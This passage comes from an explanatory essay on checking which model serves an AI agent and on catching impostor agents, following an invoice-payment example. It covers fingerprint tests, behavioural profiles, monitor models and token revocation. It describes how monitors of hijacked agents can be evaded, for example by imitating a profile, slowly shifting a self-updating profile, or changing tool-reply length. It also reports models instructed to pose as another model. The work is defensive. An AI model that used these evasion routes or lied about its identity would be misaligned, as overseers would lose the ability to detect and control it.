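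A model that passed the fingerprint test could still perform much worse through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackled a harder case, in which the provider swaps only some of the replies. Their test runs the advertised model on each reply and measures how surprising the text is:

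*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σ*σ*ₜ²

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's probabilities. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all replies together, so the test first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the replies with a *z* above 3. An honest service produces a few of these, so the test raises an alarm only above a threshold of five to eight in 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

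The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the closest one, the previous release of the same model. The test detected it 33% and 42% of the time in the two settings with short replies. It almost never detected it in long replies from the developer's own platform, even when a quarter of the replies were substitutes. Services with heavily compressed weights also passed the test on short replies.

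The test needs the advertised model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. A dishonest provider can also prepare for fingerprinting. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) cheaply trained weak models to imitate stronger ones, and the imitations consistently passed the fingerprint tests the researchers tried. Even a perfect test of this kind would describe only the service as a whole, so an investigator couldn't use it to find out which model handled invoice 4711.

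### What the company can do for invoice 4711

If the orchestrator uses a closed model, the company can't rerun it and relies largely on its own records and the vendor's. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models, logs calls to them only if the customer turns logging on. The company should turn it on, and should buy directly from the vendor or a documented partner, because a reseller adds another party who can swap the model.

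An open model gives the company much better options. The most practical today is probably to run it on a deterministic server, on an attested machine from a large cloud provider, and log the prompt, seed, settings and weight hash. This adds a few percent to the running cost, and an auditor with the same weights and type of GPU can repeat any decision. If the company serves Sable's whole-number version from the start, it can wait for a dispute before proving anything. When Northfield complains in March, the company can prove the December decision in a minute and a half, provided it committed to the weights and kept the prompt and seed.

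A tester can check this by running one invoice through a smaller model, deleting a sentence from the prompt for a second, and typing the reply to a third by hand. The auditor should be able to identify all three by rerunning the day's decisions.

A rerun would not detect some kinds of cheating. Someone who wants a particular answer can try twenty seeds and log only the run they like, and that run will pass the check. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed partly from a random value that the client chooses. But a cheater can also reword the prompt until they get the answer they want, so the log should contain every attempt.

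A proof about the model doesn't cover the rest of the agent. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider can run the right model and invent the results of the tools it calls. In Ana's job, a false supplier record would go into the prompt, and the proof wouldn't show that it was false. The program around the model could also discard a correct answer and order a different payment. To rule this out, the investigator has to compare the model's output with the order that reached the payments API.

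Even when the tools and the program are trustworthy, the decision can be wrong. If the model reads 400.00 euros as 40,000, a proof will only confirm that the model produced the figure 40,000. To catch the mistake, somebody has to compare the amount with what the company ordered.

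## Detecting an impostor by its behaviour and revoking its access

A thief who copies the invoice reader's private key and credential can sign whatever a relying service requires. The login server issued the credential, the signature is fresh, and the identifier is correct. But the thief may behave differently. The real invoice reader opens a single invoice and returns its contents to the orchestrator, while a thief might open three hundred.

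### Building a profile of the invoice reader

A behavioural profile is a statistical description of how an agent normally acts. The company can build one from a gateway's records of past runs:

| Feature | The invoice reader | A possible impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Opens a scan and recognises its text | Lists or exports the archive |
| Order of calls | Opens a scan after a request for it | Opens scans that nobody requested |
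| Timing | Starts within seconds of the request | Works at three in the morning |
| Data touched | One invoice | Hundreds of invoices, or payroll records |
| Counterparties | The archive and the orchestrator | An unknown server |
| Writing style | Short replies in a fixed format | Long or oddly phrased replies |

With session-bound identities, a reader that exists for one minute has no history of its own, so the profile has to describe all readers with the same code, model and prompt. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current agent frameworks don't keep such baselines from one session to the next, so the company would have to build them itself.

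*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds profiles for a clinic's agent and for a procurement agent, whose work is close to Ana's. It needs only the order of the tool calls and each tool's input and output, not the agent's prompt. It arranges the tools in levels by the order in which normal runs use them, and splits each run into short recurring sequences. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. A new run has to match known sequences and meet their conditions. If the invoice reader opened invoice 4712 after a request for 4711, the order of its calls would be normal, but the run would fail the condition. One version caught 97% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs, but only 58% without the levels and the splitting.

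Many actions together can form a pattern that helps identify an agent, even though the same prompt may lead it to act differently each time. Otsuka and colleagues object that this variation stops behaviour from serving as a sign of identity, but I would treat it as a good reason to distrust any single action. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of 14 language models was controlling a browser agent from its clicks, scrolling, keypresses and timing on Wikipedia and Amazon. The classifier's average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.07. An invoice reader that makes three calls gives a classifier very little data, so its profile has to rely on actions that genuine readers almost never take.

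### Scoring one run

A likelihood ratio turns the comparison into a number. For each action *x*ₜ, the company estimates how often a genuine reader would take it after the previous action, and how often an impostor would. The score adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

*S* = Σ log₁₀ [P(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁, impostor) / P(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁, reader)]

A score of 0 means that the run fits both equally well, and a score of 2 means that an impostor would be 100 times as likely to produce it. Here is a short run with invented probabilities:

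| Action | Reader | Impostor | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the scan of invoice 4711 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| Lists the whole archive | 0.002 | 0.20 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Opens another invoice | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 1.08 |
| Returns a result to the orchestrator | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Whole run | | | 451 | 2.65 |

The third row assumes that genuine readers list the archive only when a scan is missing, and then usually stop with an error. A normal run omits the two middle actions and scores about −0.4.

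The impostor column is the weak part of this method because most companies have few recorded impostors to learn from. They can stage attacks or use the average behaviour of all their other agents instead. The reader column has a smaller problem, because an action missing from the past runs would get a probability of zero and make the score infinite.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids the zeros by adding one to every count. It uses a similar calculation to identify the model behind an agent from the way the agent repairs failed tool calls. The six candidate models were GPT-4o and five substitutes instructed to pose as it. The method identified the right model in 96.0% of trials with 50 test inputs each, and in 65.2% of trials with one. Accuracy fell to 77.0% when the researchers ignored the order of the repairs, and a classifier based on writing style reached only 29.6%. The order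 of actions probably deserves more weight in a profile than writing style does.

The company also has to choose the score threshold for raising an alarm. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activations. At a low threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 12% of normal cases. Doubling the threshold made it miss 15% of malicious ones.

### A second model that watches the first

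OWASP's guide recommends using a second model to profile an agent's behaviour and detect deviations that may indicate a false identity. The guide doesn't specify what the second model should read.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor of roughly this kind. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls, and asks whether the latest call pursues a goal the user didn't set. It leaves out the tools' outputs, so the small print on an invoice doesn't reach the monitor directly. They also trained simpler detectors, including one that reads the sequence of tool calls. They used two collections of agent runs: AgentDrift, which is synthetic, and AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of commercial models.

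*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) put an overseer in charge of a group of agents that chose chess moves together. Some of the agents argued for bad moves.

| Study and detector | What it looked for | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B, procurement agent | Abnormal tool calls | 93% | About 6% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: sequence detector, AgentDrift | Hijacked agents | 68% | 4.5% |
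| Abbasi and colleagues: AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | Hijacked agents | 88% | 3.8% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: the same monitor, AgentDrift | Hijacked agents | 87% | 31% |
| *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*: overseer | Agents that argue for bad moves | 34% of their turns | 1 in 796 harmless turns |

None of these studies tested impersonation with a stolen credential. The hijacked agents used their own credentials, the chess "imposters" were members of the group, and AgentTrace tested models that lied about which model they were. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) comes closer, because it recognised 50 individual agents from their network traffic with 86.7% accuracy. But none of those agents was pretending to be another, which would be harder to detect.

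AlignmentCheck would probably miss some impostors because it compares an agent's actions only with the request. A thief who starts his own run with the orchestrator's key also writes the request, so his actions match it. To catch him, the second model needs the agent's profile as well as the request.

A company also can't assume that a detector trained elsewhere will work on its own agents. No detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. One of them was almost perfect when they trained it on AgentDojo instead, mostly because it had learned to recognise a few fixed attack phrases. False alarm rates vary widely between detectors. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions one that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

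### Ten impostors in a million sessions

Suppose impostors account for 10 out of 1,000,000 sessions, and a detector catches 99% of impostors and wrongly flags 1% of genuine sessions. It raises

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

so only about 0.1% of its alarms are true. With 300 invoice sessions a day, Ana's company would meet an impostor about once a year and get roughly 1,000 false alarms in the meantime. By then, people may well have stopped reading them.

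An impostor would be 451 times as likely as a genuine reader to produce the run that scored 2.65, but genuine readers are 100,000 times as common, so the chance that an impostor produced it is about 1 in 220. The score would have to reach 5 for that chance to be 1 in 2.

Real detectors raise mostly false alarms even when attacks are far more common. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions contained a hijacked agent, a detector that considered both the tools an agent used and its general behaviour would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. At the same rate, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be true on AgentDojo, but only 5% on AgentDrift.

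A second test as accurate as the first helps a lot if their errors are independent. Applied to the 10,010 or so alarms, it would leave about 10 true and 100 false ones, so about 9% would be true. A third independent test would raise that share to about 91%. But two language models that read the same log may flag the same harmless oddity. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with two different models, their verdicts agreed at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, partly because both were often right. A better second test uses different evidence, such as the orchestrator's record of which invoices it requested.

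Reducing false alarms can also matter more than catching every impostor. If the chess overseer's rates applied to these million sessions, it would catch only three of the ten impostors but raise about 1,260 false alarms instead of 10,000, so each alarm would be nearly three times as likely to be correct. However, one false flag in 796 turns is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

### Imitation and harmless changes

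An impostor who knows an agent's habits can copy them. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) notes that an unauthorised party can submit a copy of an agent's stored state that keeps its memories and behaviour, while an authorised update can change both considerably, so behaviour alone can neither prove nor disprove identity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and connect to the network in the same pattern, so rules based only on behaviour flag both or neither. The proof by Ramil and colleagues that profiles reveal tampering has the same limit, since it covers only tampering that pushes some measured feature past the alarm threshold.

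But imitation also restricts the thief. If he has the orchestrator's key and keeps to its profile, he can pay only known suppliers, in ordinary amounts, for invoices that exist. But to get the money, he has to pay an account of his own. The profile should therefore give most weight to actions an attacker needs for his goal, and little to features he can change without affecting it. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on the length of the tools' replies, which an attacker can influence. Its detection rate fell from 77% to 3% when they changed that length.

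Harmless updates cause the opposite problem by making a genuine agent look like an impostor. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added a fixed browsing procedure to the agents' prompts, their classifier's score on one shopping task fell from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining it on the new prompts raised the score to 0.955. New tools can have the same effect. When every tool name was unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate of Abbasi and colleagues' sequence detector rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names during training kept the rate at 5 to 7%.

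The company should run test invoices through each new version and build its profile before releasing it. A profile that updates itself from every live run would be easier to maintain, but an attacker could gradually shift it until his behaviour counted as normal. During the changeover, fixed rules such as "a new bank account needs Ana's approval" are more reliable because they don't depend on the profile.

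Profiles also raise privacy concerns, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) notes, so the company should limit who can read them.

### What an alarm should trigger

When nearly all alarms are false, an alarm shouldn't be enough to shut an agent down. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts people too often loses their trust within a day. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to stop the company's payments. The response should depend on the strength of the evidence and on what the agent is about to do:

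- A fresh proof of identity is cheap enough for every alarm. The login server sends a new nonce to sign and repeats the environment check. This exposes a thief who has only a copied token, and usually one who uses a stolen key on another machine. It doesn't expose an intruder on the agent's own machine, or a hijacked agent.
- A narrower permission lets the run continue with less power, for example paying only accounts on file, up to 500 euros. It limits the damage whatever caused the alarm, and if the alarm was false, a few larger payments have to wait.
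- A stop makes sense if the proof fails, or if the next action is hard to reverse, such as a transfer to a new account. The payments API holds the payment until Ana has approved it on her phone.

OWASP's sixth playbook, on communication between agents, similarly recommends lowering a suspicious agent's permissions until someone has reviewed the anomaly.

The chess experiment suggests that even a mild response can help. In one setting, the group followed an imposter's argument for a bad move in 4.0% of the turns the overseer flagged and 19.6% of the turns it didn't. But the overseer missed about two thirds of the imposters' turns, so the overall rate fell only from 19.7% to 13.9%.

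### Cutting off a confirmed impostor

Suppose the company confirms that somebody else is using the key of orchestrator `b81f`. The order of the next steps matters, because an impostor who can still log in will replace whatever the company takes away:

1. Suspend the identity. The issuer and the login server stop giving `b81f` new credentials, and the company isolates its machine without erasing the memory or files, which may contain evidence.
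2. Revoke its tokens, including refresh tokens and any keys it obtained for older systems.
3. Withdraw the delegations it passed on. Exchanged tokens survive the second step, so the company has to search the login server's records for every token with `b81f` in its chain of actors.
4. Rotate keys. The company replaces every key that the impostor could have read, not only the agent's own. Doing this before the suspension could hand him the new keys.
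5. Notify the services and outside organisations that accepted `b81f`, and give them the time from which they should distrust it. Automatic signals should go out as soon as the suspension starts.
6. Reconstruct from the log what the impostor did, and reverse whatever can still be reversed.

The third step has to cover unfinished work as well as tokens. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent's plan has changed, that a cached result can remain available after access to its source is lost, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. The company should also cancel queued payments and scheduled retries. OWASP adds that blocked agents may try to return under a different identity.

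### Shared signals and cached tokens

A payments API that only checks signatures accepts a revoked token until it expires. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay. The API can also check with the login server whether each token is still valid, which is called introspection. This adds a call to each request, and an API that caches the result for a minute may accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

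Kasselman and colleagues suggest a third approach, in which services send each other warnings through OpenID's Shared Signals Framework. The framework has two main sets of messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers risks to a whole account, such as a disabled or compromised one. A simplified CAEP message about the orchestrator could contain:

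```
{"iss":"https://login.example",
"aud":"https://payments.example",
"iat":1796378490,
"subject":"spiffe://company.example/orchestrator/b81f",
"event":"session-revoked"}
```

The login server signs the message, and the payments API checks the signature because otherwise anyone could shut down the orchestrator with a forged warning. If the signature is valid, the API ends the session, discards cached tokens and refuses new requests from `b81f`. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to stop using cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. After a less serious warning over the same channel, the API can instead reduce the agent's privileges or demand a new token with tighter limits.

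Suppose a thief copies a bearer token at 10:00:00, the company suspends the orchestrator at 10:01:30, and the token expires at 10:05:00. Without a revocation signal, an API that only checks signatures accepts the token for another three and a half minutes after the suspension. If a signal arrives two seconds after the suspension, the API rejects the token from 10:01:32. The API has to store the revocation only until the token expires, so the list of revoked tokens stays short.

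Warning signals can fail unnoticed, because a service receives nothing both when there is nothing to report and when the connection is broken. Regular test messages make a broken connection detectable. To measure the whole revocation process, a tester can suspend a test agent that is sending a harmless request to every service once a second. The time between the suspension and the last request a service accepts is that service's actual revocation time.

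### Agents with more than one source of authority

Withdrawing a delegation is harder when several people use the same agent. Suppose the payment agent works for Ana through her orchestrator and for Ann, the finance director, through her treasury agent. If the company withdraws Ana's delegation and shuts down everything below it, Ann's payments stop too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for this. They treat delegations as a graph *G*, in which each edge *e* passes authority from one principal to the next. Removing *e* invalidates

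*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to some original source of authority, and ∖ means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn edge.

Before the withdrawal, authority reaches the orchestrator, the invoice reader, the treasury agent and the payment agent. Once the edge from Ana to the orchestrator is removed, authority reaches only the treasury agent and the payment agent, so the rule invalidates the orchestrator and the invoice reader. The payment agent stays active for Ann, but its tokens for Ana must be revoked, or it could keep spending in Ana's name.

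Shared agents may be common. The VERA study replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input, each 20 times, in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 13 of the 25, an agent received authority from more than one parent, and in 8 the agent was shared between deployers.

The rule assumes any single path is enough. But if a payment needs approval from both Ana and Ann, losing either approval should stop the payment. The rule also covers withdrawn delegations but not compromised agents. If the thief controls the payment agent, the company has to suspend the agent for everyone, including Ann.

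### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce systems, which hold companies' sales and support records. The tokens belonged to the chatbot's connection, so the thieves didn't need an employee's password or second factor. A profile of the chatbot's normal behaviour might have caught them, because a sales chatbot has little reason to export records in bulk.

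Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift chatbot's tokens, which also cut off customers until they reconnected. But the thieves had searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking the tokens didn't cancel these, so each customer had to find and replace the secrets in its records. A company that stopped after the second step of the procedure would have left those secrets usable.

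### Following the impostor through the log

The last step takes the longest, and AI investigators are not yet reliable at it. *LEGION* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated security incidents. Agents scored between 37% and 76% on a case of diverted invoices where ordinary-looking emails arrive over several weeks. In cases like this, they noticed the first suspicious event but didn't trace its delayed consequences through other channels. They scored between 50% and 83% on two kinds of insider theft with valid credentials.

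An investigator of Ana's case should therefore list every token that `b81f` obtained or passed on and trace each one to its last use. Because the thief and the orchestrator signed with the same key, the investigator also has to compare the log with the payments API's records and the bank statement. This comparison has to start before the first alarm, since the thief may have behaved normally for days before he listed the archive.
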